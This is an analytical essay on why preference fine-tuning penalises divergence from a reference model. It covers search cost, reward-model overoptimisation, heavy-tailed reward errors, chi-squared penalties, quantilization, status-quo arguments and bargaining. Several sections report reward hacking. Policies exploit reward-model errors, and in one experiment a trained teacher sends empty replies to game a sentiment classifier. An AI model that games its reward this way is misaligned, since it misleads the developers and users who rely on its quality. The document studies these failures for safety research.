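Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table compares the two methods at similar numbers of draws.

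| Rejection sampling | Average draws | Expected reward | Best-of-n | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.2 | 0.81 | n = 4 | 0.95 |
| β = 0.5 | 10.3 | 1.38 | n = 10 | 1.37 |
| β near 0 | 20 | 2.00 | n = 20 | 1.64 |

With about four draws, best-of-n does better, because rejection sampling sometimes discards a good answer and later accepts a worse one. With 20, rejection sampling does much better than best-of-n. It uses the fact that no answer can score above 2, so it draws until C appears, whereas 20 fixed draws miss C 36% of the time.

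A developer who pays for every draw has a sound reason to settle for less than the best answer. The reference model's probabilities belong in the calculation because they determine how long a search will take. This argument doesn't require the reference model to have any authority. The model is just the sampler the developer has, and one that produced C more often would be better.

Even here, the KL penalty doesn't measure the full search effort. At β = 1, the tilted policy is only 0.25 nats from the reference model, while the logarithm of 4.2 draws is 1.44. The difference of 1.19 is the gap between the highest reward and the policy's expected reward, divided by β. Ortega and colleagues' derivation has the same two parts. The total search effort is the KL divergence plus the average effort of searching within an option, and they define an option's utility as a constant minus its own search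 effort. Utility and effort are therefore in the same units. In fine-tuning, the reward comes from people's comparisons, so the developer has to choose how to convert between reward and effort.

### Who pays after training?

In the original theory, the agent incurs a cost of deliberation each time it makes a decision. A fine-tuned language model, however, uses the same amount of computation to produce the next token whether its probabilities match the reference model's or differ greatly from them. At β = 0.5, the trained policy needs one draw to do what would take 10.3 draws from the reference model. Training therefore removes the cost that made it reasonable to stay near the default.

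The rare answer D from the earlier example has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 10. At β = 1, a rejection sampler that allows for D needs about 12,400 draws per accepted answer, and hardly any of the accepted answers are D. Getting D nearly every time takes about a million draws per answer, so anyone who can only sample should take C instead. But suppose a labeller writes D out and the developer trains the model to give it. D then takes no more computation to produce than an answer of the same length that the reference model gives all the time, yet the objective still subtracts 13.8β from the score of a policy that always gives D.

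KL divergence is a poor measure of the cost of training, which weakens the reply that the penalty represents that cost. Training does use a lot of computation, and a method that learns from its own samples may need a great many before it finds an answer like D. But as Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, any cost like KL divergence depends only on the starting and final distributions, not on how the system got from one to the other. Such a cost also gives no way to weigh time against memory or power.

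Training is also a one-off expense, and spread over a billion answers it comes to very little per answer. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore accept a much larger departure from the reference model than one who expects light use, but the usual objective has no term for how often people will use the model.

Ortega and colleagues offer a subtler account of the cost. An agent that tried to calculate the cost of its own thinking would have to think about that calculation too, and so on without end. They therefore imagine an agent that tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it, then acts on whatever policy it has reached. To an observer, it looks as though the agent had been maximising utility minus a cost. A training run that stops because the money has run out fits this description fairly well. A run with a fixed penalty doesn't, because more training only brings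 the policy closer to the optimum for that β. The developer has chosen this limit despite having the resources to go further.

Gottwald and Braun likewise suggest treating the trade-off as an "as if" description, since a system can behave as though it were balancing utility against information without representing either. This avoids the regress but does little to help a developer choose β. A developer whose resources aren't scarce has no reason to build a policy that looks like the choice of an agent with scarce resources merely because a finished policy can be described that way.

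Models that write out their reasoning before answering do use extra tokens to deliberate, but the KL penalty doesn't track that either. A long chain of reasoning adds nothing to the divergence if the reference model would have written it with the same probability, while a short answer that the reference model would rarely give can add a great deal.

### Which default would a rational agent choose?

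So far we have taken the default as given, but if an agent can choose its default, the theory specifies which one is best. Gottwald and Braun (2019) consider an agent that faces many situations but must use the same default in all of them. In each situation, the agent incurs a penalty for moving from the default to a suitable policy. The default that maximises average free energy is the average of those policies, weighted by how often each situation arises.

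Suppose the agent faces two equally common situations. In one, the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and in the other they are 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the best default gives A and C a probability of one half each and gives B zero probability. The agent then picks the better of A and C 88% of the time in either situation, and its two policies average to the default. The average free energy is 1.43, compared with 1.17 if the agent had to start from the reference model's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

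With the best default, the average KL cost equals the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the situation. The problem is then the same as one in rate-distortion theory, the study of how faithfully a message can be sent through a channel of limited capacity. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* explains the connection by treating a policy as a channel from what an agent perceives to what it does. It credits the economist Christopher Sims with introducing this idea as rational inattention.

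Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and can study those payoffs at a cost. The person's best strategy has the form of the tilted policy, with the overall probability of choosing each option replacing the reference probability. These overall probabilities are part of the strategy, not a default given from outside, and they depend on what the person believes about the payoffs before studying them. A condition in Matějka and McKay's supplementary material (2014) implies that each one equals the average probability of choosing that option across all the payoffs the person might face.

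Developers don't select a pretrained model in this way. Its probabilities are also a kind of average, but of what people wrote in their own situations and for their own purposes. That average would be the best default for a system that had to write what those people wrote, but an assistant answering medical questions needs an average over good answers to those questions.

A supervised fine-tuned model is closer to the recommendation because its training examples are meant to be good answers. The reference model that Rafailov and colleagues trained on the answers people preferred is closer still. If those answers are typical of what people want, the model's probabilities approximate the theory's recommended average.

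Another difficulty is that the average is the best default only because the default has to be fixed before the agent knows which situation it is in, whereas a reference model receives the same prompt as the policy and can adapt just as well. When the default has all the information that the policy has, the best default is the best policy itself, and the divergence between them is zero. Rather than freeze the reference model, a developer who followed the theory would keep improving it as evidence about good answers came in, until there was no reason left to depart from it.

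## Does staying close to the reference model protect against a wrong reward?

A developer may also want to stay close to the reference model because the reward model could be wrong. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its score is only a proxy for what people want. The answers in those comparisons usually come from the reference model or a similar model, so developers have little evidence about how well the reward model scores other kinds of answers. If an answer that the reference model would almost never give gets a very high score, the answer may be excellent, or the score may be wrong. Staying close to the reference model keeps the policy's answers similar to those in the comparisons, where developers have more evidence about how accurate the scores are.

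Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among those people compared, the reward model may learn that length is good in general, and training will then keep lengthening answers after extra length has stopped helping. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people start aiming at it.

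### A game against an adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that maximising free energy is equivalent to playing a game. The developer chooses a policy, then an imaginary adversary subtracts a cost c(y) from the reward of each answer and pays the developer for doing so. In the scaling that Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) use in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, the payment is

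β × (average of exp(c(y)/β) over the reference model's answers − 1)

Raising c(y) slightly lowers the developer's expected reward in proportion to π(y), and raises the payment in proportion to ref(y) × exp(c(y)/β). The adversary does best where the two are equal, so

c(y) = β × log(π(y) / ref(y))

With these costs, the payment is zero and the average cost over the policy's answers is β × KL(π, ref), which leaves the developer with expected reward minus the usual penalty.

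In the running example at β = 1, the adversary's best response to the tilted policy is as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Adversary's cost | Reward after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| C | 2 | 1.44 | 0.56 |

The adversary raises A's reward, which offsets the penalty for cutting the other two. Ortega and Lee prove that the rewards after the adversary's changes are always equal when both sides play optimally. A policy that always answered C would do much worse, because the adversary could cut C's reward by 3.00, to −1.00.

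This leads to a guarantee about real errors. Let an answer's error be its measured reward minus its true reward. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that if the errors fall within a certain set, the policy's true reward is at least the value of the penalised objective. Since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, one can extend the result to any errors:

true reward ≥ measured reward − β × KL(π, ref) − β × log(average of exp(error/β) over the reference model's answers)

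Suppose the reward model overrates C by 1 and scores A and B correctly. At β = 1 the last term is 0.08, so the guaranteed true reward is 0.48, and the tilted policy's actual true reward is 0.60. If the reward model overrates A by 1 instead, the last term is 0.79 and the guarantee falls to −0.23. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the reward model is accurate on common answers and wrong on rare ones, as assumed in the argument for caution. But the average inside the logarithm grows exponentially with the size of an error, so a large enough error can make the guarantee useless even if it occurs on a very rare answer.

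The equivalence between the KL penalty and an adversary who changes the rewards holds for any reward and any reference model, so it can't show that a particular reward model's errors are the kind the penalty protects against. Ortega and Lee point out that other penalties correspond to other adversaries, and that having no penalty corresponds to an adversary who can't change the rewards. A developer who uses the KL penalty for protection is therefore assuming that the reward model goes wrong in a particular way.

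### Over-optimisation in experiments

Testing that assumption directly would take a vast number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

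The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed d × (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-n sampling, it followed d × (a − b × d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

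The rise and fall suggests that a policy should not go too far from where it started, but it doesn't show that a penalty is a good way to keep it close. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more gold reward. The penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but they were confident enough in it to leave the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their training algorithm already limited how far the policy could move in each update, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

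They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add very little divergence. A KL budget that is safe for one training method may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

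### How far can the policy safely move?

If closeness makes up for a lack of evidence, the safe distance should depend on how much evidence developers have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out this relationship for a simple model in which each possible answer has an independent reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can beat the reference model's average true reward by more than

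σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL budget limits how selective the policy can be, and the number of comparisons limits how many answers the developer knows anything about. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors in the reward model.

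The useful budget therefore grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M. If we ignore p, this doubles the useful budget and raises the greatest possible gain by about 41%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold reward on new prompts. This amount rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M, and the pattern held slightly less closely when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about as well. The researchers only chose among existing answers or reweighted them, so the experiments don't show what happens when developers train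 a policy. The labels also came from a model again, not from people.

With a fixed β, the reference model has the same influence no matter how many people developers survey. The result improves on the Bayesian reading in this respect, because if the purpose of the penalty is to protect against a wrong reward, developers have a reason to loosen it as they collect more comparisons, although only gradually.

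### Rare errors of enormous size

The guarantee from the adversarial game fails for every β if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, because the average of exp(error/β) is then infinite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero.

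Such a policy nearly always copies the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with a very large error. Suppose the chance that the reference model's answer has an error above x is 1/x³, so the chance of an error above 1,000 is one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% adds about 10 or more to its average measured reward. The table compares this heavy-tailed case with a light-tailed one, in which the chance of an error above x is exp(−x).

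| Policy | KL if the chance is 1/x³ | KL if the chance is exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| Errors above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of answers | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

Both policies gain at least about 10 points of measured reward. In the heavy-tailed case, a policy that exploits larger and rarer reward errors can make this gain while staying nearly identical to the reference model, so its true quality hardly changes.

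Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the policy's true quality rise without limit. There is therefore little need for a strong penalty with these errors, although the penalty doesn't help against heavy-tailed ones.

Real reward models probably fit neither category. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. For one of them, they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have raised a policy's average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of divergence. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall, which the theorem rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend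 on quality. They describe a case where the reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling answers. Nearly all the answers with the highest scores would then be middling.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce its own errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss over a moderate one if the cap gave both the same reward.

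### A stricter penalty

Another option is to change the penalty. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/ref(y), so it rises slowly as the policy makes a rare answer common. The chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself:

chi-squared = ½ × average of (π(y)/ref(y) − 1)² over the reference model's answers

A policy that always gives D, the answer with a reference probability of one in a million, has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 500,000.

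Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared divergence matches what developers actually know. Fitting a reward model to comparisons between the reference model's answers keeps its average squared error on those answers small. They show that the average error on another policy's answers is at most roughly

√((1 + chi-squared) × average squared error)

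If a policy has a small chi-squared divergence from the reference model, the reward model is about as accurate on the policy's answers as on the reference model's. Huang and colleagues combine the chi-squared and KL penalties by changing one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each policy-to-reference probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and R and β is the penalty weight, the best policy can make an answer at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about exp(R/β). With R = 2 and β = 0.05, these limits are about 41 and 2 × 10¹⁷.

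One of their examples shows how this helps. Half the time, the reference model gives a decent answer, worth ½. It also has two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. All its other answers are worth 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. The data then can't show which of the two is good, and the reward model may rank them the wrong way round.

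If it does, the KL penalty alone at β = 0.1 leads to a policy that gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time. With both penalties, the policy gives that answer 3% of the time and the decent answer 93% of the time. Increasing β with only the KL penalty moves the policy back towards the worthless common answers, and no value of β gets the decent answer above 83%. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which the KL penalty performs badly at every β.

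Their general guarantee is that, given enough comparisons, the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference model covers well. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the compared answers come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the best policy. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

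The stricter penalty also makes excellent rare answers harder to reach. D has a reward of 10 and starts with a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.5, its probability rises to 99% with the KL penalty alone, but only to about 17 in a million with both penalties. That is the right outcome if nobody has ever checked an answer like D, but it wastes an excellent answer if D is as good as its score.

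### When the reference model imitates someone trustworthy

All these arguments assume that the reference model behaves safely. A developer might trust a group of people, train a model to predict what they would do, and use it as the reference model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay close to that model and still do things those people would never do.

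Part of the problem is that a policy and a trusted person can both have a small KL divergence from an imitator of that person, while the policy's divergence from the person is large. Suppose the person never does X, while the imitator and the policy each do it 0.5% of the time and are otherwise identical to the person. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, and the policy's is zero. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something the person never does.

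The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then updates on what it sees. Any hypothesis that has predicted the person well so far can be extended with the clause "once event E happens, do whatever earns a high reward". If E has never happened, the original and extended hypotheses have made the same predictions, so the evidence so far can't favor either one. The extended hypothesis has less weight only because its program is longer. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the extended hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight.

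The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the person starting to seek reward when E happens. A policy that does this diverges from the imitator by a total of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues. This limit depends on how simple it is to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, not on how careful the person is.

More data helps little. It lets the imitator rule out the extra clause for events it has seen, but new situations keep arising, and some of them are simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

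No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with the pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B. They trained a policy to play a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral was the reference model and also generated the student's lines. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score of how positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply scored as neutral. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The smaller budget equals the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful writing.

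With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student sent empty replies too. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a share of empty replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

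With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores an anxious student in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was further from real people than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the idea that a small budget can allow simple, inhuman behavior, but it doesn't test the theorem's assumption that seeking high reward is itself simple to describe.

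The proposed solution is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of still plausible hypotheses about the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one hypothesis has the teacher staying silent 2% of the time and answering 98%, while another has the teacher always answering. The imitator then gives silence a probability of zero and answering 98%, and asks a person for help the remaining 2% of the time.

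If the true description of the person is in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator's chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

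Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of different models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to rely on such a collection where a mistake could be catastrophic. They also accept that limiting a system to what people might do could prevent it from doing much better than people.

### Limiting every answer separately

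A KL budget limits only the average divergence from the reference model, so a policy can use the whole budget on one kind of answer. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how much more likely each answer can become. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's answers by reward and samples at random from the top fraction q, so no answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference model.

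In the running example with q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of all of C's probability, 0.05, and 0.05 of B's. The quantilizer therefore gives each answer half the time, for an expected reward of 1.5. If the reference model does something disastrous once in a million answers, the quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000, however high its score from the reward model. A quantilizer with this q can have a KL divergence of up to log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference model. A policy limited only by that KL divergence could do the disastrous thing about 20% of the time.

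The protection is only as good as the reference model. If C turned out to be harmful, the quantilizer would have raised the rate of harm from 5% to 50%. The limit also has to apply to whole answers rather than individual tokens, since a factor of ten at each token would multiply to 10²⁰ over twenty tokens. Like the chi-squared penalty, quantilization keeps D rare, at no more than one answer in 100,000.

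### When closeness protects

Staying close to the reference model protects best when the reward model is reliable on the reference model's usual answers and makes its serious mistakes elsewhere. It protects much less against mistakes that people make when judging familiar answers. As Gao and colleagues note, labellers may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and experiments with a gold reward model leave this problem out. If the reference model repeats a popular misconception and the labellers believe it too, both the reward and the penalty favour the false answer.

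The reference model also has to do harmful things so rarely that the policy's permitted departures from it are tolerable. It should give probabilities close to zero to conduct that nobody has observed, which conflicts with how developers train language models. A good predictor gives some probability to continuations it has not seen, and the theorem behind DPO requires every answer to have a nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator, by contrast, gives protection by assigning probabilities of zero.

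Collecting more comparisons often protects better than staying close to the reference model. Gao and colleagues estimate that a model would reach a higher true reward if it moved the same total distance from the reference model in several rounds rather than one, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons for each round.

In the running example, caution gives little reason to favour A. If developers collect 1,000 comparisons of answers sampled from the reference model, about 70 will be between A and C, which is enough to measure the 88% preference for C to within about eight percentage points. Those comparisons are direct evidence for C's high score, but at β = 1 the policy still gives A almost twice as often as C.

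## Does the reference model deserve deference as the status quo?

Even if developers knew that the rewards were right, someone might still want the policy to stay near the reference model simply because it already exists. People who defend the status quo in politics and ethics usually have one of two reasons. Some think that changing something that works is risky, a worry that should fade as they learn more about the change. Others think that a thing's existence is itself a reason to keep it, even if the replacement would certainly be better.

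The main texts on these positions discuss governments, works of art and human biology. None of them mentions language models, so applying them to preference fine-tuning requires inference.

### Inherited practice as tested knowledge

In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke gave the argument from risk its classic form in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. Burke thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". An inherited opinion may hold wisdom that nobody can fully put into words, and it tells people what to do in an emergency, when they have no time to reason. People should therefore use "infinite caution" in pulling down an institution that has served society tolerably well for ages. Burke accepted some change, and thought the French could have repaired their old constitution and built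 on its foundations.

The KL penalty looks rather Burkean, since it favors a departure from the reference model only when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. A pretrained model also learns from something like Burke's "general bank" of inherited wisdom. It learns habits of courtesy, explanation and argument from an enormous number of writers, and no developer could write all of those habits down as rules.

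But Burke's argument depends on long use. A practice earns trust because generations have lived under it and had the chance to notice and mend its faults. Text on the internet hasn't gone through that process, and it includes advice that harmed people alongside advice that helped them. The usual reference model is even further from a tested practice, because developers have only just finished fine-tuning it and the public has never used it. Restoring the earlier state is also much easier than in Burke's case, because developers who dislike the result of a training run can go back to the stored checkpoint, at least before release.

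A model that millions of people had used for years would have a better claim to deference. Its users would have run into many of its faults, and its developers would have fixed some of them. If developers used such a model as the reference, Burke's argument would carry some weight for the kinds of request those users had made.

In the same book, Burke defends hereditary wealth, and he grants that twenty-four million people should prevail over two hundred thousand only if a constitution is "a problem of arithmetic". Preference fine-tuning is largely arithmetic on people's choices. A Burkean who defends the reference model has to explain why habits inherited from old writing should sometimes outweigh what most people choose, even though that writing contains injustice as well as wisdom.

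### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. The bias does not depend on risk. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes a passage in which Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. According to Cohen, that person treats the statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself is worth caring about.

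Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, expresses the bias as a threshold. A new thing should replace an old one only if it is better by more than a certain bonus, which the old thing gets for already existing. The tilted policy also has a threshold, which is the reward lead a rare answer needs to overtake a common one.

The resemblance doesn't go very far, though, because developers keep a frozen copy of the reference model when they fine-tune. Someone who wanted to preserve the reference model for its own sake would need only to store that copy, since making a second model resemble it preserves nothing more.

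Cohen's argument also applies only to things that are valuable apart from their consequences. As Nebel points out, nobody has reason to regret losing one $10 bill and gaining another, because a banknote is only a means to other things. A checkpoint is more like the banknote than the statue, because a developer normally values it for the answers it helps to produce.

Other philosophers think the reason to preserve things is that people are attached to them. Nebel attributes one such view to Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that breaking these attachments is painful. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that a thing's historical significance can explain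 many of Cohen's examples.

An unreleased checkpoint has hardly any history, and only a few engineers know it. But someone who has talked to a released assistant every day for two years may well be attached to its manner, and would lose something if the next version were curt. That gives developers a reason to preserve the released model's manner or keep the old version available, but not a reason to stay close to whichever checkpoint they happen to use in training.

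Bader asks whether Cohen's bias should extend to existing things that are bad. The KL penalty makes no exception for them. In the running example, a policy that never gives A incurs a penalty of at least 1.20β, whether A is a kind remark or an insult. Bader also shows that a bonus for existing things can make a mistake permanent. If someone wrongly picks the worse of two replacements, that replacement then gets the bonus, which may be large enough to rule out switching to the better one. Something similar could happen when developers update the reference model during training, since each update creates a new status quo.

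### The reversal test

People often favour what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose the combination they had and 5.7% chose the other group's, which was cheaper. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose their own and 5.8% chose the other group's.

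Bostrom and Ord call such a preference status quo bias when it is a mistake, and they propose a test for it. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is better than the levels on both sides of it. Few levels have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did.

Suppose a reference model declines to take a side on a disputed moral question 60% of the time. Comparisons suggest that people would prefer 40%, but a developer wants to keep the fine-tuned model near 60%. If the developer would also have resisted a move to 80%, they need a reason to think that 60% is about right, other than the fact that the reference model does it.

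One can extend the test to the whole model by asking whether the developer would defend an equally fluent reference model with different values. Model families differ measurably in the views they express, and the same rewards lead to different policies when the reference models differ. A developer who would defend whichever model the company already had may have a good reason to stay near some fluent model, but has no reason to prefer the values of this particular one.

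The status quo can pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. They accept, for instance, that evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. But they also note that evolution selects for reproduction, which is a poor guide to many other things people care about. A similar warning applies to pretraining, which selects for accurate prediction of text.

They also accept that the disruption caused by a change can outweigh its benefits. The United States may be right to keep its units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Changing a model can be similarly disruptive when people have built software and habits around it, so this reply also works best for models already in use.

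Risk is a reason to stay close to the reference model only if the expected losses from moving away exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. Developers who worry that the reward is wrong can sometimes meet this condition, but their reason is then distrust of the reward, and they would not object to moving away from the reference model if they could trust the reward.

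Bostrom and Ord's second test accounts for all these replies. In their example, a poison is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent enhancement to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence begins to rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would then add poison to the water to stop the rise, which suggests that the enhancement would have been good even without the poison.

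The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a developer thinks a model should agree with about 20% of users' mistaken claims, because a more candid one would put people off. A faulty batch of data would raise the rate to 30%, so the developer adds examples of candour to keep it at 20%. Later the developer removes the faulty batch, and the rate drops to 10%. If the developer wouldn't then train the model to return to 20%, 10% was probably the better rate from the start.

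### Two groups and one average

A status quo can also protect people from one another, if nobody has to accept a change that leaves them worse off than they are now. The KL penalty gives a much weaker guarantee, which Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, state as a limit on how far training can move the policy. The reference model is itself one of the policies that training could choose, and its divergence from itself is zero. The best policy must score at least as well:

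expected reward of best policy − β × KL(best policy, ref) ≥ expected reward of reference model

The best policy's expected reward is at least β × KL higher than the reference model's. Since the divergence can't be negative, the best policy never has a lower expected reward than the reference model. In the running example at β = 1, the gain in reward is 0.46 and the penalty, β × KL, is 0.25.

The guarantee covers only measured reward, and it may not hold if training ends before reaching the optimum. It also doesn't depend on the penalty, because a policy that maximised reward alone would do at least as well. Most importantly, it applies to an average over people.

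Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y, and the reference model gives each half the time. Of the people affected, 70% value only X and 30% value only Y. Each person gets a utility of 1 from the answer they value and 0 from the other. If the reward is average utility, it is 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the tilt multiplies the odds of X by exp(0.4/β).

| Policy | Probability of X | Average utility | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
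|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.1, average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.69, consistent with the guarantee, but the minority loses nearly all of its utility. Increasing β strengthens the penalty and reduces this loss, but no finite β eliminates it.

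Averaging causes the loss of minority preferences, and the penalty reduces it slightly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that without a penalty, the best policy ignores minority preferences. Even with one, a reward fitted to comparisons can make the policy more lopsided than the preferences themselves. If 70% of people choose X over Y, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap between their scores at log(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 0.1, that gap raises the odds of X to nearly 4,800 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF and DPO can magnify a majority's preferences by several orders of magnitude in this way.

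An even split passes the reversal test on one ground. Bostrom and Ord note that when people start out equal, any change to one person's welfare creates inequality, so the status quo is better in that respect than a change in either direction. But this is an argument for equality, so it would favour moving away from the reference model if that model had given X 90% of the time.

### What a disagreement point protects

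Bargaining theory has a standard way to protect each party. In John Nash's version, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) sets out, each party has a disagreement point, the utility it gets if the parties fail to agree. No party would accept an agreement that gave it less. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points.

If the reference model supplied the disagreement points in the example, each group would start with 0.50. Any increase in X would harm the minority and any increase in Y would harm the majority, so the two groups would keep the even split.

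Both groups could do better if there were a compromise answer W that everybody values at 0.6. If the reference model gives X and Y 45% of the time each and W 10%, both groups start with 0.51. Under the penalised objective at β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives X 91% of the time, so the majority gets 0.95 and the minority gets 0.06. The Nash solution always gives W, so both groups get 0.60.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the Nash solution with two alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and the egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain. Both would also select W here. Treating each person, rather than each group, as a party changes the Nash solution only a little, to about 0.615 for the majority and 0.578 for the minority.

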